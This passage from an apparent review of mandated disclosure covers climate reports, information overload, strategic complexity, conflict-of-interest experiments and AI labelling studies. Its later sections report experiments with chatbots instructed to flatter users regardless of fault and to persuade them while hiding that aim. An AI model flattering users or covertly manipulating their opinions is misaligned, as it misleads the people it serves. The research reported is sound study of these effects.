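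The experts then have to pass on their judgement in another form, such as a rating, a warning or a binding decision. Somebody has to pay for the reading, and the people who rely on it need a way to tell whether it was done well. A share trader who misreads a filing loses money, but an inspector who overlooks a paragraph may never learn of the mistake.

### New Zealand's climate reports

New Zealand was the first country to require large companies, banks, insurers and fund managers to publish comprehensive reports on how climate change could affect their business. The duty covered about 170 organisations and applied to financial years starting in 2023. One of its aims was to change where investors put their money.

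*Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework* (Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the country's climate disclosure rules using evidence to the end of 2025. The External Reporting Board, which writes New Zealand's reporting standards, paid for the review. The researchers interviewed 20 organisations in 2023 and 18 in 2025, ran surveys in both years, and collected more than 700 reports. They used a language model to check each report against 58 requirements, and its answers matched human checkers' about 91% of the time.

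The reports became much fuller between 2020 and 2023, with the average number of relevant passages per requirement rising more than tenfold. Organisations also said that preparing the reports had made their boards pay more attention to climate risk. But the investors, lenders and insurers for whom the reports were intended had not consistently changed their decisions. Interviewees gave reasons that included "low readership", inconsistent methods, unreliable data and the small weight of climate risk compared with other financial measures. Only seven of the 18 organisations interviewed in 2025 were investors, lenders or insurers, so this finding comes from a small sample.

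Other results suggest that some people do use the reports. Among companies that already reported fairly fully before the duty began, better reports were followed by easier trading in their shares. Gehricke and colleagues suggest that investors find these companies more credible. Companies that had reported less saw no such benefit. The New Zealand market is also small enough for unusual trades to distort the figures.

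Reports may also reach investors indirectly, through firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. These firms read disclosures, and the ratings of New Zealand companies rose after the rules came in. However, raters often give credit for publishing information regardless of what it says, so a higher rating can mean that a company has written more. The review found no link between fuller reports and lower emissions relative to a company's size in the following year.

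The evidence that the reporting duty changed investment is weaker than the review's summary suggests. The researchers analysed the holdings of New Zealand funds and concluded that the duty was already changing how fund managers invest. The average fund's holdings did have better ESG ratings and lower carbon intensity after the duty took effect, but carbon intensity did not fall significantly more in funds that had to report than in funds that did not. Funds that had to report improved slightly more on one rating firm's environmental score, by about one point. Most of the holdings were in foreign companies, so a worldwide trend towards cleaner investments could explain much of the general improvement.

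An earlier working paper by some of the same researchers, *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025), found that funds with the duty reduced their carbon intensity compared with other funds. It relied on ready-made fund ratings from the data company Morningstar, which covered New Zealand funds poorly before 2020. The 2026 review traced the funds' actual holdings, including those held through other funds, and used company data from more than one provider. The difference in carbon intensity disappeared in that analysis, which deserves more weight.

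New Zealand and the European Union are reducing the number of organisations that must report. In October 2025 New Zealand announced that it would raise the reporting threshold for listed companies from NZ$60 million to NZ$1 billion and exempt managed investment schemes. Fewer than 80 organisations will still have to report. In December 2025 the European Parliament agreed to cut the number of companies covered by the EU's sustainability reporting rules from about 50,000 to about 10,000. The United Kingdom is instead changing what companies report. Its current standard lets them leave something out if they explain why, and a newer international standard will replace it. In the United States, the SEC now requires every full fund prospectus to begin with the summary that Beshears and colleagues tested.

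## Why disclosures grow and why added text can reduce understanding

The average US annual report was about six times as long in 2014 as in 1995, yet professional readers still missed important changes in these reports. Extra text can reduce understanding even when every sentence is true, because readers who run out of time or patience stop before the end.

### A reader with a limited attention budget

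A small model shows how the harm arises. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A reader has an attention budget of B words. A document of L words contains k material facts, spread evenly through it. The reader starts at the top and stops when the budget runs out, so the expected number of material facts read is

k × min(1, B/L).

Suppose a reader will read at most 2,000 words of a disclosure. If the document is 2,000 words long and contains ten material facts, the reader sees all ten. If the drafter mixes in 6,000 words of immaterial text, the reader gets through a quarter of the document and sees 2.5 of the facts on average. The chance of missing a particular fact that would have changed the decision is 75%. If the ten facts are scattered at random, the chance of seeing all of them is about one in a million (0.25¹⁰).

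If the 6,000 added words are instead as dense in material facts as the original, the document contains 40 facts and the reader still sees only ten. The reader is no worse off if the drafter puts the most important facts first, but a drafter who puts the unfavourable ones last can disclose everything the law requires and still keep those facts from almost all readers.

In the model, the budget stays the same however long the document is. In practice, a long document may discourage people from reading. If seeing 8,000 words cuts the budget to 400, the reader of the padded document sees half a fact on average. High stakes increase the budget, so somebody facing surgery may read far more than somebody joining a social network. The model also counts every fact read as understood, so it gives an upper limit on understanding.

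Readers can get more out of their limited reading time. A reader who skims at three times the normal speed passes 7.5 of the ten facts in the padded document, but this beats careful reading only if they take in more than a third of those facts. Headings that let the reader skip half of the immaterial text reduce the effective length to 5,000 words, which raises the number of facts read to four. Searching makes length almost irrelevant for someone with a specific question, if the drafter used the word they search for, but it doesn't help with a risk the reader has never thought of.

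In the model, brevity has no value in itself. If a document already fits within the budget, shortening it can only remove facts, as may have happened with the three-page consent form in the 2026 trial.

### Information overload in the laboratory

In the model, added text does harm only by pushing other facts past the point where the reader stops reading. Researchers who study information overload make the stronger claim that more information can also make people worse at using what they do read.

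*Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (Jacoby, Speller and Berning, 1974) reports an early test, an experiment with 192 housewives that varied the number of brands and the amount of information about each. It says only that the results "tend to confirm" a limit on how much information consumers can use. According to the summary in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013), participants became less able to pick the best product when the amount of information was high. A companion study found that participants also spent less time on the information once it passed a certain amount. If so, the attention budget shrinks as the text grows, and the model above is too optimistic.

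Part of the first result could be an artefact, because someone who chooses at random picks the best of four brands 25% of the time and the best of 16 about 6% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall as brands are added even if nobody is overloaded. Evidence for overload has to come from comparisons that keep the number of brands the same and vary the amount of information about each.

The dispute over information overload continued into the late 1980s. Keller and Staelin concluded in 1987 that consumers could not protect themselves from overload, and that overload depended on the average quality of the information as well as its quantity. Critics welcomed the distinction between quality and quantity but argued that the data did not clearly demonstrate overload.

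Evidence from real decisions is hard to interpret. Persson cites work by Cronqvist and Thaler on a Swedish pension reform that offered savers 456 funds. A third made no active choice and ended up in the default fund. Persson considers overload a likely reason, but people who trusted the government's default or never got round to choosing would also have ended up there.

The stronger claim therefore remains uncertain. Even without it, the case against long disclosures holds if people stop reading, which is clear from the click logs, and if the added text matters less than the text it displaces.

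### Why nobody counts the total

Lawmakers and agencies usually judge each disclosure rule by itself, but readers face the disclosures from all the rules together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 50 forms at a mortgage closing has 1,000 words and the borrower will read only 5,000 words in total. Every form could pass when tested alone, but the borrower would read the equivalent of only five. An agency would have to test its form together with all the others to detect this problem.

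Accumulation within a single document is even harder to detect. Adding an immaterial 100-word warning to the 8,000-word document above lowers the number of material facts read from 2.50 to 2.47. No affordable trial could measure that loss. But 40 such warnings lengthen the document to 12,000 words and reduce the number of material facts read to 1.67, a third fewer.

Persson shows how a similar problem arises among sellers who compete for a buyer's attention. In her model, a seller pays to send a message, and the buyer can examine only two offers closely. When messages are expensive, only sellers with good offers send them, so the buyer can safely pick any two. As messages become cheaper, sellers with poor offers join in, and the buyer has to sort through them. Eventually good offers are so rare that sorting isn't worth the effort, so the buyer picks at random and does worse than when there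 were fewer messages. Persson compares overload to pollution and congestion because each seller acts sensibly but ignores the burden on everyone else.

Lawmakers decide who sends mandated notices, but they too have little reason to count the burden. Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame failed disclosures partly on the politics of enacting them. After a scandal, a mandate lets a legislature act without spending much public money or banning a product that some voters want. Most of the burden is readers' time, which appears in no public budget. Removing a mandate is less attractive because a legislator would have to explain why people should no longer be told something.

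Agencies could provide a check by testing disclosures before requiring them, but they seldom do. Fraas and Lutter (2016), in *How Effective Are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, found that US agencies infrequently base disclosure rules on valid, controlled studies. According to a summary from the Batten School at Lutter's university, they looked for measured improvements in comprehension in major rules issued between 2008 and 2013 and in four agencies' reviews of existing rules. They found enough good examples for four case studies. An untested rule may still be a good one, but HUD's disclosure of mortgage brokers' pay looked sensible until economists tested it and found that it led people to choose more expensive loans.

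The discloser's lawyers have their own reason to add text. Suppose that leaving out a sentence creates one chance in 10,000 of a $1 million claim. Including it saves the company an expected $100 and costs it almost nothing, because it is readers who spend time on the extra text. The same calculation favours adding each further sentence. A lawyer can reason this way without wanting to hide anything, and one of those sentences will occasionally help a reader. But cutting text exposes the lawyer's client to a risk, while the benefit goes to readers.

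### Why sceptical readers should force plain disclosure

Some disclosers want to hide unfavourable facts, and making a disclosure longer or harder to understand for that purpose is called strategic complexity. A classic argument in economics implies that it shouldn't work.

The argument began with voluntary disclosure. Suppose sellers have products of quality 1 to 10, and each can either prove its quality at no cost or stay silent. If all stay silent, buyers expect average quality, about 5.5. The seller with a 10 does better by proving it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so the seller with a 9 does the same, and so on down the scale. In the end only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain, and buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if buyers know that sellers have the information and are suspicious enough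 of silence.

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin tested the argument in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld less favourable news, and receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that immediate, repeated feedback moved play towards full disclosure, although players' stated beliefs remained too trusting.

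Disclosers under a mandate can't stay silent, but they can often still choose how hard their information is to use. Unravelling should apply here too. If only sellers with bad news write complicated reports, the best of them gains by writing a simple one. The next best then has the same reason to simplify, and so on until only the worst seller's report is complicated. A reader who sees a complicated report should therefore assume the worst without having to read it.

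### An experiment with true but difficult reports

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested whether this happens by having 294 people aged 25 or under play a game in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants played 30 rounds in random pairs. In each round, one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report it truthfully but could choose how many numbers the report contained, from 1 to 20. A one-number report showed the secret number itself, and a 20-number report showed 20 integers between −10 and 10 that added up to it.

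The other player, the receiver, had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses. After every round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report, the guess and their own earnings.

Unravelling predicts that only senders with a 1 would ever choose a long report. In the experiment, many others did so too.

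| Secret number | Senders choosing 15–20 numbers | Senders choosing 1–5 numbers | Average guess, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

Long reports benefited senders with low numbers because receivers guessed too high. Across all reports of 15 or more numbers, the average secret number was 3.7 and the average guess was 4.2. Some of this gap arose because the computer entered a random guess for receivers who ran out of time. Without those receivers, the gap was about 0.4, which is modest on a ten-point scale. The median guess was correct for every secret number.

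Addition errors are another possible cause, because a receiver who adds up wrongly when the answer is 1 can only guess too high. But a receiver who understood the game would have corrected for this. Long reports usually had low totals, so receivers who were unsure of their sum should have lowered their guess. Those who lowered it by the right amount would have been roughly right on average.

Receivers were overly suspicious of long reports in general, but did not apply that suspicion when they received one during the game. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what number they would expect behind a report of 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5, lower than the true average of 3.6. When the same people received such reports during the game, they guessed 4.2 on average.

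Jin and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Someone who is sure of their own sum sees no reason to adjust it, whatever they believe about senders' motives. On a test of four sums, each with 20 numbers, 72.5% of the 160 participants thought they had answered at least three correctly, but only 63.8% had.

The evidence for this explanation is not conclusive. Participants stated their beliefs only at the end and were not paid for accuracy. When Jin and colleagues tested statistical models, one with naive receivers, who ignore senders' motives, fit the guesses almost as well as one with overconfident receivers. Both fit much better than a model with neither bias. In the published version of *Complex Disclosure*, Jin and colleagues (2022) say only that receivers could be naive or overconfident. The difference matters for policy because a warning about sellers' motives might help a naive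 reader, but an overconfident one already knows about those motives and needs a simpler report.

Experience helped receivers less with complex reports than it had with silence. The share of possible earnings they lost on complex reports fell from about 18% to about 13% over the 30 rounds. But senders learned too, and those with a 1 increased the average length of their reports from 14.5 numbers in the first ten rounds to 16.0 in the last ten.

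More effort didn't reliably protect receivers either. Those who answered a long report within 33 seconds tended to guess in line with their general beliefs about long reports. Jin and colleagues suggest that working longer on a complex report may make people rely too much on their own reading of it. This explanation is tentative because the receivers who answered quickly may have differed in other ways.

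The experiment therefore contradicts the assumption that readers will treat a difficult report as they would treat silence. When a seller is silent, buyers have only their suspicion to go on, but when they get a difficult report, they try to interpret it and put too much weight on the result. In this experiment, anyone who could add quickly could always find the answer. Consumers usually have a harder task because they may not know which fact to look for.

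### Overload as a sales strategy

A seller can also hide a fact by surrounding it with others. Persson analyses when this pays. Suppose a product is worth $100 to a buyer if it suits her and costs her $300 if it doesn't, and let α be the chance that it suits her. If she learns nothing more, she buys when

100α > 300(1 − α), which means α > 0.75.

If α is 0.7, she doesn't intend to buy, so the seller has an incentive to explain the product clearly because she may find that it suits her. If α is 0.8, she already intends to buy. Learning the truth would raise her expected gain from $20 to $80, but there is a 20% chance that she would then decide not to buy, so the seller can only lose from her learning more. Borrowers at a closing and shoppers at a checkout are usually in this second situation, because they have already chosen the product when the disclosure arrives.

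Persson describes three tactics for such a seller. The first is distraction, in which the seller raises another topic that interests the buyer, even one in which the seller has no stake. The second is obfuscation, which the seller uses when the law requires disclosure of an unwelcome fact. The seller mentions that fact along with many topics that don't matter. In the attention-budget model, someone who can read only 2,000 words is certain to see a given fact in a 2,000-word document but has only a 10% chance of seeing it in a 20,000-word one.

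The third tactic changes the product itself. The seller splits the price or the benefits into more parts while keeping the total the same, so that the buyer has to understand more items to know what the product is worth. An annual fee might become a monthly fee, a transfer fee and a charge for paper statements. These items are all relevant, so a ban on padding would not cover them.

Persson (2018) concludes that regulating the format of a disclosure as well as its content can help against obfuscation. But a rule that requires an easy format can fail if the product itself is designed to be complicated, and regulators may then have to restrict the design. These conclusions come from a mathematical model, which can show that a tactic would be profitable under certain assumptions but not how often sellers use it.

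### Telling strategy from necessity

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know whether a discloser could have written something simpler. Some field evidence fits the strategic explanation. In Célérier and Vallée's study of investment products that banks sell to the public, cited by Jin and colleagues, the more complex products were also more expensive and worse for customers. That pattern could also arise if complex products cost more to provide.

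Strategic complexity can affect expert readers too. Jin and colleagues also describe a model by Perez-Richet and Prady in which a firm needs approval from a certifier, such as a credit-rating agency. Complexity makes the firm's report harder to understand, and the certifier may respond by lowering its standard for approval. Even a good firm may then add complexity, so the certifier can't conclude from a difficult report that the firm's product is bad.

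Company announcements also suggest that difficult writing doesn't always go with bad news. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* sorts US companies' earnings announcements from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price reacted. It finds that companies with very good or very bad news wrote more complex disclosures than those with middling news. The differences are small, however. The groups' average scores on the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, appear to differ by less than a quarter of a year.

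Length or a poor readability score is therefore weak evidence of concealment. A better test would compare how the same discloser presents favourable and unfavourable facts about the same product. If a low introductory rate appears in one plain sentence and the later rate takes a page of definitions, the product's complexity can't easily explain the difference.

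## What happens when people are told they are being influenced

Some disclosures describe the adviser instead of the product. A doctor may have to tell patients that a drug company pays her, and a chatbot's developer may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine. These disclosures are often a sentence or two long, so most readers can finish and understand them. It is harder for readers to judge how far the adviser's interest has distorted the advice and to correct for it.

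### Advisers who had to reveal their pay

An adviser has a conflict of interest when their duty to a client clashes with their own gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to test what happens when the client learns about the conflict. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full.

The participants were 147 students, who played either advisers or estimators for six rounds. An adviser examined a jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator received this suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if the guess was more than $5 off.

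The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned money on the same scale as the estimators, so they shared the estimators' interest in accuracy. Others earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. The researchers hid this conflict from some estimators and disclosed it to others, in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average per round | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
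|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators seem to have become more sceptical, since the gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by about $2.50. But the suggestions had risen by $4. Estimators earned about a fifth less than when the conflict was hidden, and advisers earned about a quarter more. Neither change in earnings quite reached statistical significance, but the increase in the estimators' errors did.

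Disclosing mortgage brokers' pay misled borrowers about which loan was cheaper, whereas this disclosure made the advice itself worse. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the client to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The coin jars were a flawed test because people tended to undervalue them. Even advisers with no reason to mislead suggested too little on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who distrusted it could move further from the right answer. The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied too widely for this to help anyone.

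Cain reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $255,000. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin-jar experiment.

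A later direct replication of the house-price study again found more biased advice after disclosure. Disclosure had little or no effect on how much advisees discounted the advice or how accurate they were, but when the replication and the original were combined, advisees were still financially worse off with disclosure. Another experiment found no detectable effect of disclosure on how often advisers deceived people, and no support for moral licensing. The claim that disclosure can worsen advice has reasonable support, at least in games like these, but the evidence that it costs clients money is weaker.

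### Why a warning may not be enough

The client's difficulty may be partly psychological. Cain describes an experiment with Moore in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Before answering, they said whether the true figure was above or below a suggested one, which was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students first read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and others read a similar warning about low answers. The warned students' answers still moved towards the suggested figure, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

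So few students read each warning that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, their task shows why correction is hard. People can know that a number is too high without knowing the right one, and if they have no better starting point, they will probably end up near the number they just read.

### When a disclosure works as a request

People sometimes understand a disclosure correctly and make a worse choice because of it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired strangers in Pittsburgh and had one person in each pair advise the other on which of two dice to roll for a prize. In an earlier test, 98% of people preferred the prizes for die A, but most advisers could win something only if the other person chose die B. The choosers saw both lists of prizes before they decided, so they didn't need the advice to spot the better die.

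The share of choosers who picked die B, the worse die, was 42% when the adviser did not reveal the conflict and 76% when the adviser had to write that "it is in my interest that you choose die B". Sah and colleagues then repeated the experiment, mostly with students, and raised the top prize to a $50 voucher. The share choosing the worse die rose from 30% without disclosure to 75% with it.

In both experiments, choosers whose adviser recommended die B trusted the advice less after the disclosure. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare the situation to meeting a beggar in the street. Once the chooser and the adviser both know that the adviser gains from die B, choosing die A means openly denying a stranger a prize.

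Choosers may have knowingly accepted a slightly worse prize out of kindness, so that someone else would win something too. That would be an informed decision. Sah and colleagues reject this explanation because choosers in the first experiment were less pleased with their choice after disclosure and didn't report enjoying having helped. But in the experiment with higher stakes, disclosure made no significant difference to how pleased they were, so the evidence against kindness is weaker than the evidence of pressure.

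Changing how people receive the disclosure can reduce the pressure. In a third experiment, 75% of choosers picked die B when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53% when choosers learned about it privately from the researchers' written instructions. All the choosers received a disclosure, so the experiment doesn't show that a private one is better than none. Sah and colleagues also found less pressure when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A patient who goes home before agreeing to an operation can do both.

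### When disclosure makes advisers more honest

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt showed clients how accurate earlier advice had been, so advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Church and Kuang let clients punish bad advisers. Sah found less biased advice in medical settings, where the professional norm is to put patients first.

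Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave advice outside it, so their clients could see that they had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a client who chose to impose a penalty could be certain that it would fall on anyone who had given bad advice. By contrast, a doctor with ties to an opioid maker might sincerely believe that the company's drug is right for a patient, and the patient may never find out whether it was.

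Cain is defending his own findings here, and his coin-jar experiments are no closer to a medical consultation. But the objection does identify an important condition, since disclosure is more likely to restrain an adviser if clients can later check the advice. Clients can often check a price forecast but rarely a single course of treatment.

Disclosure may also help when advisers can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare*, published in Psychological Science, reports this benefit in three experiments with real money. A doctor who would have to tell patients about a company's payments might decline them, and her patients would then have nothing to correct for.

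### Labels that identify an AI author

The usual disclosure for AI is simpler than a statement about pay because it only identifies the author as a machine. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024 (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025; published in PNAS Nexus in 2026). Each person read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

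The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The label was believed by 94.6% of participants who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human label. Yet support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. The estimated difference was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

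Without a label, only 31% of participants thought an AI had written the message, so people already knowing the author can't explain this result. The label gave many readers new information but didn't change how they judged the arguments. The word "expert" in the AI label may have helped the message persuade people, and few people held firm views on the four policies. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one, but they were one of several subgroups that Gallegos and colleagues examined.

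### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

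Participants saw one of three banners above the chat, or none. The shortest identified the chatbot as an AI. A longer one added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The longest also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or otherwise repair the damage.

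The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two longer warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give "a false sense of protection".

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because the effects on people's opinions of the chatbot were small too. The longest warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by a similar 0.09, which was not. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a result as evidence of no meaningful effect only if its confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Of the four tests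 of how the longer warnings affected users' own judgements, only the test of the longest warning's effect on willingness to make amends met that standard.

The safest reading is that these warnings have little or no effect on how people see themselves. The study had no group with a chatbot that pushed back, so it can't show what share of the flattery's influence remained despite the warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues rely on earlier experiments for evidence that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

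### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared an AI label with a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose. In a preregistered experiment in July 2026, they asked 1,500 UK adults to chat with an OpenAI model about one of 60 policies. The model was instructed to win the user's support for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that aim. All participants knew the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy.

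A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, identifying the chatbot as an AI. The remaining third saw the same AI label and a longer card, which began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The longer card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, reproduced the main part of its instructions and disclosed that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim.

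| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support for the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjusting for people's starting views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. Disclosing the intent and instructions cut the chatbot's effect roughly in half, an adjusted reduction of 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2).

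The experiment tested the card under unusually favorable conditions. Participants had to stay on it for at least ten seconds and then exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Even so, about a fifth could not correctly recall the intent disclosure afterwards. The effect would probably be smaller on a phone screen that lets people tap past the card, and it might fade as people get used to such cards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. The reduction appeared in both the more and the less persuasive halves of that set, but the experiment doesn't show what the card would do on issues where people hardly change their minds.

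### Why intent mattered when authorship did not

Almost everyone in the UK experiment already knew what the AI label disclosed, but many readers in the American experiment learned something new from the label and still changed their views just as much. Prior knowledge therefore can't fully explain why the labels didn't reduce persuasion. A better explanation is that authorship has little to do with whether an argument is sound. A true statistic about drug prices, for example, supports the same conclusion whether a person or a machine wrote it.

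A source's purpose affects how much its evidence is worth. If a neutral source gives five facts in favour of a policy, a reader may assume that there are few against it. If the source's task is to win support, the reader should expect that it has left out others. The intent card gave people this reason to discount the case and showed them in which direction to adjust.

The warning about flattery was vaguer. Users learned that the chatbot "may" agree with them when they were wrong, although its instructions guaranteed that it would take their side. Each user could assume it agreed this time because they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that people accept a bias in general but don't think it applies to them. They also suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not reduce.

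These explanations come from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in country, model, topic and outcome. The intent card combined the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part caused its effect. A direct test would be to show users of the flattering chatbot its instruction to treat their behaviour as justified, and compare the effect with that of the vaguer banner.

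The coin-jar estimators also knew what their adviser wanted, yet disclosure did not help them. One difference is that their advisers knew about the disclosure and could respond by exaggerating more. In the UK experiment, the chatbot had no information about which card a person had seen, so it could not adjust. A campaign that had to show everyone the card could try different instructions for the chatbot until it found some that worked despite the card. The 6.3 points therefore measure how people respond to the disclosure before the persuader has had a chance to adapt.

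The social pressure that Sah and colleagues found was probably weaker here as well, because rejecting a chatbot's argument does not deprive a watching stranger of a prize.

### A smaller effect is not the same as better judgement

The experiment has no standard for how far a well-informed person should have moved, so the fall from 13 points to 6 can't be read as a gain in understanding. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked 12,681 of the chatbot's factual claims with an automated method and rated 95.7% of them accurate. People who saw the intent card were less moved by information that was mostly true, though moving less may have been wise because the information was also one-sided.

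A disclosure can reduce persuasion and leave people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. In an invented example, a sound case for a policy should raise a person's support by 10 points and a bad case shouldn't change it. Without a disclosure, the sound case raises support by 12 points and the bad one by 4. A disclosure that halves both effects reduces these shifts to 6 and 2. The person is now closer to the right answer on the bad case (2 points too far instead of 4) but further from it on the sound case (4 points short instead of 2 too far). The difference in response between the two cases has also fallen, from 8 points to 4.

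A disclosure that improved judgement would reduce the effect of bad arguments much more than the effect of good ones. None of these AI experiments tested this, because none varied the quality of the arguments. Researchers could test it by giving people strong or weak cases, with and without the disclosure, and comparing their views with those of people who had time to study both sides.

Some results suggest that people thought harder after reading the card. Compared with people who saw no disclosure, they reported looking for flaws and mentally arguing back more, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer. But people can look for flaws to learn whether a claim is true or to keep their existing opinion. The researchers did not test whether people who saw the card were better at spotting the few claims that were false.

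Unchanged opinions do not show that the AI labels failed to inform people. A reader may know that an AI wrote a message and still find it convincing, just as a patient may understand the risks of a treatment and still choose it.

### The EU duty to identify AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it has applied since 2 August 2026, two days after they finished collecting their data. They tested the idea behind this requirement on people in the UK and did not study how companies in the EU are complying with it.

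The duty does most to inform people when they might otherwise be mistaken. Almost nobody in the UK experiment took the chatbot for a human, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label later remembered one. In the American study, readers of the unlabelled messages were far less certain who had written them. People might also want to know they are talking to a machine for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as before telling it something private.

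These experiments offer little support for the duty as a protection against persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a disclosure of purpose to it, modelled on the EU's rules for political advertising, which require political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. Those rules do not cover chatbots. The proposal would also require campaigns to describe their instructions honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

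Intent cards would also harm honest campaigns. People who saw the card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign, even though its chatbot had mostly told them the truth. A health department that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to show the same kind of card, and might persuade fewer people as a result.

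## Where disclosure works and what distinguishes those cases

The card that halved a chatbot's persuasive effect was brief, covered one subject and reached people just before they needed it. A hygiene grade in a restaurant's window has the same advantages, and for years scholars treated it as the model of effective disclosure. If grades make restaurants cleaner, mandated disclosure can work, and lawmakers need to know which other disclosures resemble a grade.

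### Letter grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. The county passed an ordinance a month later, and from January 1998 its health inspectors gave each restaurant a letter grade on a card, with an A for a score of 90 or more. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result before they sat down.

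Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%, compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders. Restaurants with an A also took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards.

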